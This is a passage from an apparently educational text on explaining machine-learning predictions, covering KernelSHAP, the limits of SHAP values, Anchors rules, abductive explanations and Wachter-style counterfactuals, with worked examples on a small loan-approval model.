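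How SHAP fills in absent features can also affect how people react to an explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations based on eight versions of SHAP with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, across 3,735 case reviews. None reliably made decisions more accurate, but people found some clearer than others. The clearest version drew each absent feature's value separately, ignoring all relationships between features, and the most confusing set absent features to zero. Conditional filling made people noticeably more confident without making them more accurate. The evidence on conditional filling is weaker than the rest because the study's fast approximation found the right top feature only 63% of the time for that version.

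### KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs v(C) for every coalition. There are 2ᴹ of them, or more than a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for use with any model, estimates the values from a sample of coalitions. It is LIME with a particular kernel:

Weight of C = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |C|) · |C| · (M − |C|) ]

"M choose |C|" is the number of coalitions of that size. The procedure is:

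1. Choose a sample of coalitions, favouring those with large weights.
2. For each coalition, make one copy of the input for every row of the background. Keep the applicant's values for the features in the coalition and take the rest from the row.
3. Run the model on the copies and average the scores. This is the estimate of v(C).
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts v(C) from which features are in C, using the weights. Its coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

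The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions. In practice, the software handles these as fixed conditions, requiring the formula to give the average score when nothing is known and the model's actual score when everything is known. Lundberg and Lee showed that if the sample includes every coalition, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

In the loan example, the other six coalitions each have a weight of ⅓. The formula 0.35 + 0.15 (job) − 0.15 (no savings) − 0.05 (default) gives 0.50 when only the job is known, whereas the table gives 0.55. The formula is off by 0.05 for four of the six coalitions and exact for the other two. No other formula that meets the two fixed conditions has a smaller squared error.

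LIME's kernel gives the most weight to copies that keep most of the original input, whereas the SHAP kernel gives equal weight to copies that keep only one feature and copies that change only one. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. Copies that keep very few or nearly all features are the most informative about single features, because they show what a feature does on its own or when all the others are already known.

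When KernelSHAP uses only a sample of coalitions, its values are estimates. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) ran it 100 times on each of 100 examples per dataset, with 256 coalitions per run. Nearly all the error was random variation between runs, with almost no bias. The variance seems to be inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many. Pairing each sampled coalition with its opposite, which contains all the features the first left out, also reduces the variance considerably.

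The method constrains the estimated values to add up to the applicant's score, however small the sample. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual values are accurate.

### Choices to record

SHAP values also depend on which of the model's outputs the analyst explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds and its final yes/no decision. The explanations could differ in which feature mattered most and even in whether a feature counted for or against the person. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so a rise in probability from 0.90 to 0.95 is almost four times as large in log-odds as a rise from 0.50 to 0.55.

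In the loan example, suppose the analyst explains the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. A quarter of all applicants are approved, so the starting value is 0.25. The SHAP values are +0.125 for the job, −0.375 for the lack of savings and 0 for the default, which never changes a decision. Savings matter most for the decision, whereas the job and savings had values of equal size for the score.

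*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. For SHAP, an analyst should record at least these five:

| Choice | In the loan example | What another choice would do |
|---|---|---|
| Output and its scale | the score | explaining the decision gives +0.125, −0.375 and 0 |
| Background | all eight kinds of applicant, equally common | approved applicants only give 0, −0.40 and −0.05 |
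| Absent features | filled independently | conditional filling gives the same values here, but not when features are related |
| Estimator | exact formula | KernelSHAP gives the same values if it uses every coalition |
| Budget | all eight coalitions and all eight background rows | a smaller sample adds random error |

For a sampled estimate, the record should include the random seed and a measure of how much the values vary between runs. The lender should also keep the background rows themselves, since nobody can reproduce the values from a description such as "100 past applicants". The record should include the software version too, because an update can change how a program fills absent features by default.

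## What SHAP values do and do not show

SHAP values compare the model's prediction for an applicant with its average prediction. People usually want to know something else, such as what to change, which features don't matter, how the model would treat a slightly different applicant, or why borrowers default, and they often try to infer the answer from SHAP values anyway.

### Large values and useful changes

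A feature's SHAP value does not show how much the score would change if the applicant changed that feature. For the refused applicant, the job and the lack of savings have SHAP values of equal size, +0.15 and −0.15, and the past default has −0.05. Gaining savings would raise the score from 0.30 to 0.70, above the loan threshold of 0.50, while clearing the default would raise it only to 0.40. Treating the negative SHAP values as points the applicant could recover would give scores of 0.45 and 0.35 instead, and would wrongly imply that the applicant needs both changes to get the loan.

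The applicant can't regain the points in this way because SHAP values measure distance from the average applicant and change when the applicant's features change. With savings, the applicant's values would be +0.25 for the job, +0.15 for the savings and −0.05 for the default. The job's value would be 0.10 higher, even though the job is the same.

Features with equal SHAP values can also have different effects on the score when changed. An applicant with no job, no savings and a past default scores 0.1, with SHAP values of −0.15, −0.05 and −0.05 respectively. Gaining savings would not change the score, but clearing the default would raise it by 0.1.

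The interaction between job and savings again causes the problem. In *STRIDE*, Ko (2025) proposes reporting interactions separately, although this makes the explanation longer. For the loan model, the result is the same as the Explainable Boosting Machine's: −0.1 for the refused applicant's lack of savings and −0.1 for having a job without savings. Gaining savings would change both to +0.1, which gives the correct total change of 0.4. For a model of Californian house prices, Ko found that removing the largest interaction from the predictions lowered R² on test data by about 0.023.

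### Zero values and irrelevance

A SHAP value of 0 doesn't show that a feature has no influence on the prediction. In an early justification quoted in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence gets a contribution of 0, and readers often reverse this. In a study of cancer trials, for example, Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's survival result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite this as an inference that SHAP doesn't support.

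A feature with a SHAP value of 0 can still affect the model's score. In the loan model, the refused applicant's job has a SHAP value of 0 when the background consists of approved applicants, but without the job, the applicant's score would fall from 0.3 to 0.1.

A different background would remove that zero. But *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example where a misleading zero appears even when the background contains every possible input equally often. The model has two yes/no features. Its output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. Otherwise, the output is 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. The input to explain is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1.

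| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a contribution of +0.25. If it comes second, it lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, a contribution of −0.25. Its SHAP value is therefore 0. x₂ contributes +0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. But x₁ = 1 is enough to fix the output at 1, whatever the value of x₂.

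*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the same kind of reversal can happen in yes/no functions with any number of features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) also finds it in models whose output can't change faster than a fixed limit, so it doesn't depend on abrupt jumps in the output. These results show that such models exist, but not how often training produces them.

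Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected score that keeps Shapley's formula but changes what a coalition is worth. A coalition is worth 1 if holding its features at their actual values fixes the output, whatever the other features are, and 0 otherwise. Anchors are based on the same idea of sufficiency. In the two-feature model, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

For a numerical output, the analyst also has to decide how large a change counts. The refused applicant's corrected scores depend heavily on this choice:

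| What counts as the same output | Job | No savings | Past default |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same decision | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a score within 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a score within 0.1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| exactly the same score | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

The first row suits a refusal letter better than the SHAP values do. But corrected scores are never negative, so the third row doesn't show that the applicant's job counted in their favour and their lack of savings counted against them.

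Checking every possible input is impractical for a complex model, so nuSHAP, the program that calculates corrected scores, can check only a sample. It counts a coalition as sufficient if the sample contains no exception. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small table of iris flowers. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is fair for the datasets with many features but not for the smallest ones.

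Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, because the two measure different things. SHAP divides up the difference between this output and the average, while the corrected score measures what is enough to guarantee the output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* rejects this defence on the grounds that SHAP values would mislead people whatever meaning one gave them. That goes too far, because in the two-feature model the output is 0.25 above average, and x₂ = 1 on its own does raise the expected output more than x₁'s value does. But the critics are right that a reader who sees 0 for x₁ will draw the wrong conclusion. The zero is an average of +0.25 and −0.25, and an analyst could prevent the mistake by also reporting the smallest and largest contributions.

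### How the model behaves nearby

Suppose an applicant's income has a SHAP value of −0.05. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, if the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, no method of interpreting the SHAP values is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting whether a slightly higher income would raise the score.

Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which isn't complete.

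The class of possible models must allow any behaviour near the input, combined with a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. The feature must also be continuous, or at least take many values, and some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input.

The proof uses models that depend on a single feature, here income. Every other feature then gets an attribution of zero, and income gets the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average. Two such models could both give a score of 0.30 to an applicant who earns €30,000. Between €25,000 and €35,000, one model adds 0.01 for each extra €1,000 and the other subtracts 0.01. Outside that range, we can set the scores so that both models average 0.35 over the background data. Income's SHAP value is then −0.05 in both models, so that value alone doesn't show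 whether earning more would help the applicant.

We can also give the first model any SHAP value we like by changing only its scores outside the range, which leaves its behaviour near the applicant the same.

The theorem applies when a user decides between two model behaviours, such as rising and falling, by applying a rule to the attributions. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise rising models at least 90% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to recognise falling ones more than 10% of the time. A user could get the same guarantees by ignoring the attributions and answering "rising" at random 90% of the time.

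These are worst-case guarantees, so SHAP could still work on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved individual features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range. They checked whether the attributions had predicted which direction would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the model's slope at the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

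The experiment on direction is a little unfair to SHAP because it relied on the rule that a high attribution means raising the feature would raise the output. That rule fails even for a linear model. If a higher income raises the score, anyone with a below-average income still gets a negative SHAP value for income. Some of SHAP's poor result therefore comes from the rule, but this objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every possible rule.

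Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. To find out whether a higher income would help, the analyst can score the same applicant at €31,000, €32,000 and so on. This takes many queries when several features have to change together. In their example, a hospital wants to know whether a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray affects a model's output. If a 5% change in those pixels changes the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 queries would detect the effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This estimate assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

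Some inferences from SHAP values remain valid despite the theorem. If the analyst knows that the model is linear, dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives the exact slope. An exact nonzero value proves that the model uses the feature for at least some inputs, provided the calculation filled absent features independently. Developers can therefore use SHAP to check whether a model uses a field it should ignore.

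*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker test, which counts an explanation as informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other cases that the original prediction had left possible. SHAP values fail even this test if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A deep enough tree can put any finite set of other cases into tiny regions of their own, give them any scores, and still produce the same SHAP values for the applicant. Collecting any finite number of further explanations doesn't help.

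SHAP values become informative if the tree's depth has a known limit. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend giving people information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. Their standard is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty, not what it makes unlikely. They accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where a wrong lead does little harm.

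### Whether the values describe the world

Some researchers use SHAP values to draw conclusions about the people or products in their data, such as what makes hotel guests satisfied. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. The researchers judged that 42% clearly treated the explanations as findings about the data and another 15% were ambiguous.

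To test this practice on data whose true effects they knew, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and used a linear formula plus random noise to approve or reject each one. A neural network trained on these decisions got 86% of held-out cases right. They then used SHAP and LIME to explain its predictions for 100 applicants and compared the explanations with the true effects. SHAP did no better than random numbers at finding the signs of the effects or ranking them by size. LIME, with its division of feature values into ranges turned off, did better than SHAP but still not well.

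They repeated the test on 100 simulated datasets in nearly ideal conditions, with unrelated features, no noise, and models that were 82% to 99% accurate. With more than about 20 features, SHAP generally got the sign right less than half the time, and LIME about half the time.

Much of SHAP's failure follows from how SHAP values are calculated. In a linear model with independent filling, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the feature's distance from its average. Suppose each extra €1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score, and the average income is €40,000. Income's SHAP value is then −0.10 for someone who earns €30,000, 0 for someone who earns €40,000 and +0.10 for someone who earns €50,000. An extra €1,000 would raise all three scores by the same amount. Even exact SHAP values for a perfect model would therefore have the "wrong" sign for about half the applicants. The study is a fair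 test of how researchers read SHAP values, but it doesn't show that SHAP explains models incorrectly.

One simulated applicant, John, had no late payments, and SHAP gave this feature its largest positive value, although credit score had the largest true effect. The average applicant had about 12 late payments, so John was unusually far from average on that feature.

Ragodos and colleagues divided each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. The average correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one rose from about 0 to about 0.6. The signs were correct more often for several features, but less often for being married and having a cosigner. The division is also unreliable for people close to the average, and it isn't exact when features interact. In the three-feature loan model, it gives an effect of 0.30 each for the job and the savings, but the true effects for the refused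 applicant are 0.2 and 0.4.

The remaining errors come largely from the neural network, which can predict well without having learned the true formula. More accurate networks gave better results, but clear errors remained even with an AUC of 0.99. The errors were worse when features were related. In the simulation, married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner, so the network could partly use one fact in place of the other. SHAP and LIME both almost always got the sign for marriage wrong, and did better when the researchers made the two features independent.

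*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general version of this problem. When features are strongly related, no complete ranking of them based on a single model can be both faithful and stable. Two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a related pair, so a ranking that is right for one model is wrong for the other. SHAP's calculation is correct for each model, and the problem comes from relying on only one. Ragodos and colleagues had some success averaging explanations over several accurate models. Averaging is reasonable for studying data, but a lender can't use the average in a refusal letter because it doesn't describe the model that made the decision.

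Even a correct estimate of these effects would describe only how features and outcomes are associated, not whether the features cause the outcomes. Suppose borrowers with savings default less often only because they tend to have steadier incomes. A model trained on their records may give higher scores to applicants with savings, and SHAP values would correctly show this. If a charity then gave applicants some savings, their scores would rise because the model uses savings, but they would be no more likely to repay. The asthma effect in the pneumonia data was misleading in the same way.

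A researcher can establish that savings help people repay only with an experiment, or with good grounds for assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both savings and repayment. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME only to suggest hypotheses for such studies. For example, a lender that saw large SHAP values for savings could offer a savings scheme to randomly chosen borrowers and compare their repayments with those of the other borrowers.

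## Finding an anchor rule

An anchor is a short rule made up of facts about an applicant that are enough to settle the decision. For the refused applicant, the rule is "no savings". SHAP values don't show which facts are enough.

### Precision and coverage

Every condition in an anchor must be true of the input. Two numbers then describe the rule:

Precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

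Coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

Here A is the rule, f is the model, x is the input and z is a randomly perturbed copy of x. Precision is how often the prediction stays the same when the rule holds, and coverage is how often the rule holds. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ at 95% and, if several rules qualify, prefer the one with the widest coverage.

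For the refused applicant, the copies are the eight rows of the loan table, and there are eight possible rules:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 75% | 100% |
| past default | 75% | 50% |
| steady job | 50% | 50% |
| **no savings** | **100%** | **50%** |
| steady job, past default | 50% | 25% |
| steady job, no savings | 100% | 25% |
| no savings, past default | 100% | 25% |
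| all three | 100% | 12.5% |

The lender refuses six of the eight kinds of applicant, so a rule with no conditions is right 75% of the time. "Past default" does no better, and "steady job" does worse because a job counts in the applicant's favour. Of the four rules that pass the 95% threshold, "no savings" covers the most applicants.

The threshold has to be higher than this base rate. If a lender refused 96% of applicants, a rule with no conditions would meet a 95% threshold, so the explanation of a refusal could be empty.

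### How the search works

Twenty features allow more than a million rules, and estimating the precision of each would take many queries to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore build rules one condition at a time:

1. Start with the empty rule.
2. Make a set of candidates by adding one condition that is true of the input.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by drawing copies that satisfy it and running the model on them.
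4. Keep the best ten candidates and extend each of them by another condition.
5. Continue until no remaining candidate could cover more than the widest rule that has passed the threshold, then return that rule.

For tabular data, each copy keeps the values fixed by the rule and takes the rest from a single real row. The values from that row therefore fit together, though they may still clash with the fixed ones. LIME, by contrast, draws every feature separately.

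Step 3 uses most of the queries. Some candidates are clearly poor after a few copies, so testing all of them equally would waste queries. Ribeiro and colleagues use the KL-LUCB algorithm, which was designed for problems like finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. In each round, it tests one more copy for the leader, which is the candidate with the highest estimated precision, and one more for the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the rival's upper limit is no more than a small tolerance, ε, above the leader's lower limit. For example, if the leader's interval is 84–94% and the rival's is 70–88%, the difference is 4 points, which is within the default tolerance of 10.

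Keeping ten candidates, a technique called beam search, limits the effect of an early mistake. It also lets the program compare the coverage of several rules, whereas a search that kept only the best candidate would return the first rule to meet the precision threshold.

For an approved applicant with a steady job, savings and no default, the search takes two rounds. The base rate for approval is 25%. In the first round, "steady job" and "savings" each raise the approval rate to 50% on their own, while "no default" leaves it at 25%. In the second round, "steady job and savings" raises it to 100%, with a coverage of 25%.

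### The two tolerances

The program only estimates precision, so its guarantee is a matter of probability:

P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the returned rule's true precision is below the threshold. By default, the prediction must stay the same at least 95% of the time, and the program must establish this with at least 95% confidence.

The other tolerance, ε, applies only to the choice between candidates. With ε = 0.1, a chosen candidate's true precision may be up to 10 percentage points below that of the best one. A larger ε makes the search faster but more likely to discard a good candidate. It doesn't lower the precision threshold, τ, because the program keeps sampling a promising rule until its confidence interval is entirely above or below τ. Neither tolerance guarantees that the rule has the widest possible coverage.

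### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME on three prediction tasks: whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether a released prisoner will be re-arrested, and whether a loan will turn out bad. For each task they trained a logistic regression, a set of boosted trees and a neural network. They then simulated users who saw one explanation and applied it to new cases.

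An anchor's user makes a prediction only where the rule holds. It is less obvious how someone would use LIME's weights, so the researchers simulated two kinds of user. One applied the weights to every case. The other made a prediction only when LIME's formula gave a probability above a cut-off, which the researchers set so that precision matched the anchors'. The results for boosted trees were:

| Task | Anchor precision | LIME precision, every case | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage at matched precision |
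|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Re-arrest | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |

Across the nine combinations of task and model, anchors' average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, while LIME's ranged from 65.7% to 81.0% when the user applied it to every case. With the cut-off, LIME covered more cases in five combinations and anchors in four. But real users couldn't have chosen that cut-off, because the researchers set it using the test data, and the right value varied from 67% to 91%.

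Because its coverage is low, one anchor describes only a small part of a model. A well-chosen set can cover much more. Ten anchors selected to cover as many cases as possible covered about half the re-arrest data. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, two rules covered 65% of an income dataset.

Individual rules can also expose a fault in a model. One anchor for a re-arrest prediction was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

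Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and re-arrest tasks, each student looked at ten of the model's predictions, then tried to predict its output for ten new cases. The students repeated this after seeing one explanation and again after seeing a second. The researchers told them to answer only if they were very confident. In the table, "answered" is the share of cases for which students made a prediction, which the researchers call perceived coverage, and "correct" is the share of those predictions that were right.

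| Explanations seen | Income: correct | Income: answered | Income: seconds each | Re-arrest: correct | Re-arrest: answered | Re-arrest: seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
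| two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

Students were faster with anchors in every comparison, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. Their precision was much higher with anchors in two of the four comparisons and very slightly higher with LIME in the other two.

Students given anchors also answered less often. After seeing one explanation of the income model, students given LIME were right on roughly 61% of all cases and wrong on 28%, while those given an anchor were right on 43% and wrong on none. Anchors are therefore better if a wrong prediction is much worse than no prediction.

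In another test, a model answered questions about two pictures. Students who saw anchors were right on 93.0% and 98.9% of the questions they attempted, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME.

Each student used LIME for one of the two tabular tasks and anchors for the other, so each figure for LIME or anchors comes from only about 13 people. The students were also used to thinking about models, and predicting a model's output is the task that rules suit best. The heart-failure clinicians who ranked anchors last had a different task, comparing patients.

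### Where anchors fail

An anchor can become too long to be useful when the prediction is close to a decision boundary. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicted with a probability of only 57% that a man earned more than $50,000. Almost any change would have reversed the prediction, so the anchor has nine conditions, including his country, race, age range, education and occupation, and hardly anyone else satisfies them all. A long rule with very low coverage is therefore a sign that the prediction was close to the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases.

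Two anchors can also conflict, with one implying approval and the other refusal for the same person, but this should be rare. If two rules each cover 20% of the same population with 95% precision, each is wrong about 1% of that population. At least one rule is wrong about everyone who satisfies both, so the overlap can be at most 2% of the population. If a conflict occurs, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

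For numerical features, the conditions are usually ranges chosen before the search, and a poor choice can make an anchor impossible. Suppose a model refuses everyone who earns less than €33,000, and the applicant earns €31,000. If the available range is €30,000–€42,000 and incomes are evenly spread within it, the model refuses only a quarter of the copies. Adding conditions on other features doesn't help, so no rule can pass. The analyst can try narrower ranges. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) mentions a variant that learns the ranges from where the classes separate, and a similar method that needs no preset ranges.

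The most serious limitation is that precision depends on how the program draws the copies. The neural network's anchors for re-arrest averaged 93.4% precision on real test cases, slightly below the 95% target. Testing a rule on real cases that the search didn't use is a simple way to detect a larger shortfall.

An anchor can omit an important exception even when its precision is estimated correctly. Suppose the lender also approves anyone with a guarantor, and 2% of applicants without savings have one. "No savings" then has a precision of 98% and is still the anchor. The rule doesn't mention guarantors, although finding one would get the applicant the loan.

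Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, searched for such exceptions among all possible inputs to boosted-tree models. One model classified animals, and its anchor for a pit viper was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins, therefore a reptile". A toad in the same dataset satisfies the rule, but the model classified it as an amphibian. They found at least one exception to more than 99% of the anchors on two larger datasets, more than 80% on another two and 3% on a fifth.

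In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), Marques-Silva cites results like these as evidence that anchors can mislead people by omitting critical features. But the guarantee allows 5% exceptions, so a single one doesn't break it. Some exceptions are also impossible inputs, such as a married person recorded as never having married. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) used background knowledge to exclude many of these inputs and found that in most tests more than 60% of anchors had no exceptions. The criticism still matters to anyone who reads an anchor as a strict guarantee, which its if-then form encourages.

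### What theory shows about text

Lopardo and colleagues analysed how Anchors explains text classifiers that count words and give rarer words more weight. They studied the usual software, which, unlike the published method, looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the widest coverage and by default replaces each word outside the rule with a meaningless token half the time.

Some of their results are reassuring. If the program could check every rule exactly, the anchor would never include a word that the model ignores. For a linear classifier, the anchor contains only words that push towards the prediction, added in order of their weight in the model multiplied by their rarity until the rule passes the threshold.

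An anchor can also omit a necessary word because the writer repeated it. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If each word appears once, the anchor correctly includes both. If "very" appears five times, the chance that all five disappear from a copy is 1 in 32. The rule "good" then has a precision of 96.9%, which is high enough for the anchor to leave out "very". With four appearances, the precision would be 93.75%, which is too low, and "very" would stay.

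When the model is very confident, many short rules can pass, and the software picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo and colleagues scored how closely the anchors for a logistic model matched the words their theory predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one set of reviews, the average score was 0.35 overall but 0.80 for reviews the model was less sure about. An analyst who runs the program several times on a very confident prediction may therefore get different anchors, all of which may be valid. The same can happen with a loan applicant who has neither a job nor savings, since "no job" and "no savings" have equal precision and coverage.

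### Reusing earlier rules

Anchors can be slow because every new explanation starts from the empty rule. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) stores a short, unfinished rule from each search. For a new input, it finds the most similar earlier input and replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest match in the new input. For example, a rule containing "best" might become one containing "nice". It then adds conditions until the rule passes the threshold.

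This reduced the average time from 513 to 59 seconds for a language model with eight billion parameters judging film reviews. With models that were faster to query, the method was only about twice as fast as the original. The language model's anchors became slightly worse. Their average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions, and their coverage fell from 10% to 9%.

### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction for every possible input, with no feature that could be left out. In symbols, a set S is sufficient if

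for every input z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

Sampling can't prove this for a model with too many possible inputs to test. The proof requires a complete mathematical description of the model, written as constraints, and a solver, which is a program that either finds an input satisfying the constraints or proves that none exists. An auditor who can only submit applications and read the results can't use this method.

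Ignatiev and colleagues had set out a general procedure in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018). It starts with all the features and tries to remove each in turn, asking the solver whether any input that matches on the remaining features gets a different prediction. For the refused applicant, it works as follows:

1. Remove the job. Everyone with no savings and a past default gets a refusal, so the job can go.
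2. Remove the lack of savings. An applicant with a default could now have a job and savings and get the loan, so the lack of savings must stay.
3. Remove the default. Everyone without savings gets a refusal, so the default can go.

The abductive explanation is "no savings", the same as the anchor. If the lender also accepted guarantors, the two would differ, because the abductive explanation would have to be "no savings and no guarantor".

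The procedure needs only one question per feature, but each question can be hard to answer. Létoffé and colleagues report that fast methods exist for several families of models, while other families require a slower search. Vidal and Ferry describe an encoding for random forests that works at a practical scale. Marques-Silva acknowledges that complex models remain the main difficulty for formal methods. The order in which the procedure removes features can also affect the result. Finding the shortest explanation is much harder than finding one from which no feature can be removed.

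A guarantee also tends to make explanations longer. The pit viper's explanation needs six conditions instead of four: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) says that abductive explanations are often too large to be practical, since people can keep only four or five interacting variables in mind. Researchers have therefore returned to rules that hold with high probability, as anchors do. Finding the best rule of a limited length is computationally hard even for a decision tree, so practical programs generally have to settle for a good one.

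A lender has its own model's formula, so it can use both methods. It could generate an anchor for a refusal, then use a solver to search for an exception to that rule. If the solver finds a realistic one, such as the same applicant with a guarantor, the lender should add it to the refusal letter.

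## Finding a counterfactual explanation

An anchor gives facts that are enough to keep a decision the same, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives a change that would reverse it. In the loan model, we can find that change by trying every possibility. The refused applicant has a job, no savings and a past default. A second applicant has no job, no savings and no default.

| Change | First applicant's score | Second applicant's score |
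|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| clear the default | 0.4 | (has none) |
| get a job | (has one) | 0.4 |
| gain savings | **0.7** | 0.2 |
| get a job and gain savings | (has a job) | **0.8** |

The first applicant needs only savings to pass the threshold of 0.5, but the second also needs a job. Most real models have too many possible inputs to try them all, so the analyst has to search.

### The loss and the search

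Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x is the applicant's actual data and y′ is the score the applicant wants. The first term measures how far the new score is from that target. The second measures how far the altered data are from the real data, and λ sets how much the first term counts. The search works as follows:

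1. Start with random values for x′ and a small λ.
2. Change x′ in small steps that reduce the total. This is how a computer trains a neural network, except that training adjusts the model's weights and keeps the data fixed, while this search does the reverse.
3. If the score is still too far from the target, increase λ and continue.
4. Repeat from other random starting points and keep the best result.

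Step 2 uses the slope of the model's output, which an outsider can only estimate from repeated queries. Other searches need nothing but outputs.

Suppose the target for the first applicant is a score of 1, and each changed feature adds 1 to the distance. The loss is 0.49λ for changing nothing, 0.09λ + 1 for gaining savings, and 0.04λ + 2 for gaining savings and clearing the default. Changing nothing gives the lowest loss when λ is below 2.5, and gaining savings gives the lowest loss when λ is between 2.5 and 20. A search that gradually raises λ therefore finds that change first and can stop.

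If the target is 0.5, the formula selects the wrong change. Having savings overshoots the target by 0.2, while clearing the default falls short by only 0.1, so clearing the default has the smaller squared error even though the lender would still refuse the loan. With a continuous feature such as income, the search could stop almost exactly at 0.5. For yes/no features, it is safer to penalise only scores that fall short, as the later method DiCE does, and to run every counterfactual through the model before using it.

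For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for feature k and the median value. If that gap is €10,000 for income and six months for the length of the loan, then earning €10,000 more counts the same as borrowing for six months less. Adding up absolute differences also tends to put the whole change into a few features, whereas adding up squares spreads it over many. One practical problem is that the MAD is zero whenever more than half of people share the same value, as they would if most applicants had no past default. The software then has to use some other scale.

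To show how much the distance matters, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. They then asked what would give each student an average prediction. The answers for one Black student were:

| Distance | Earlier grades | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (actual data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
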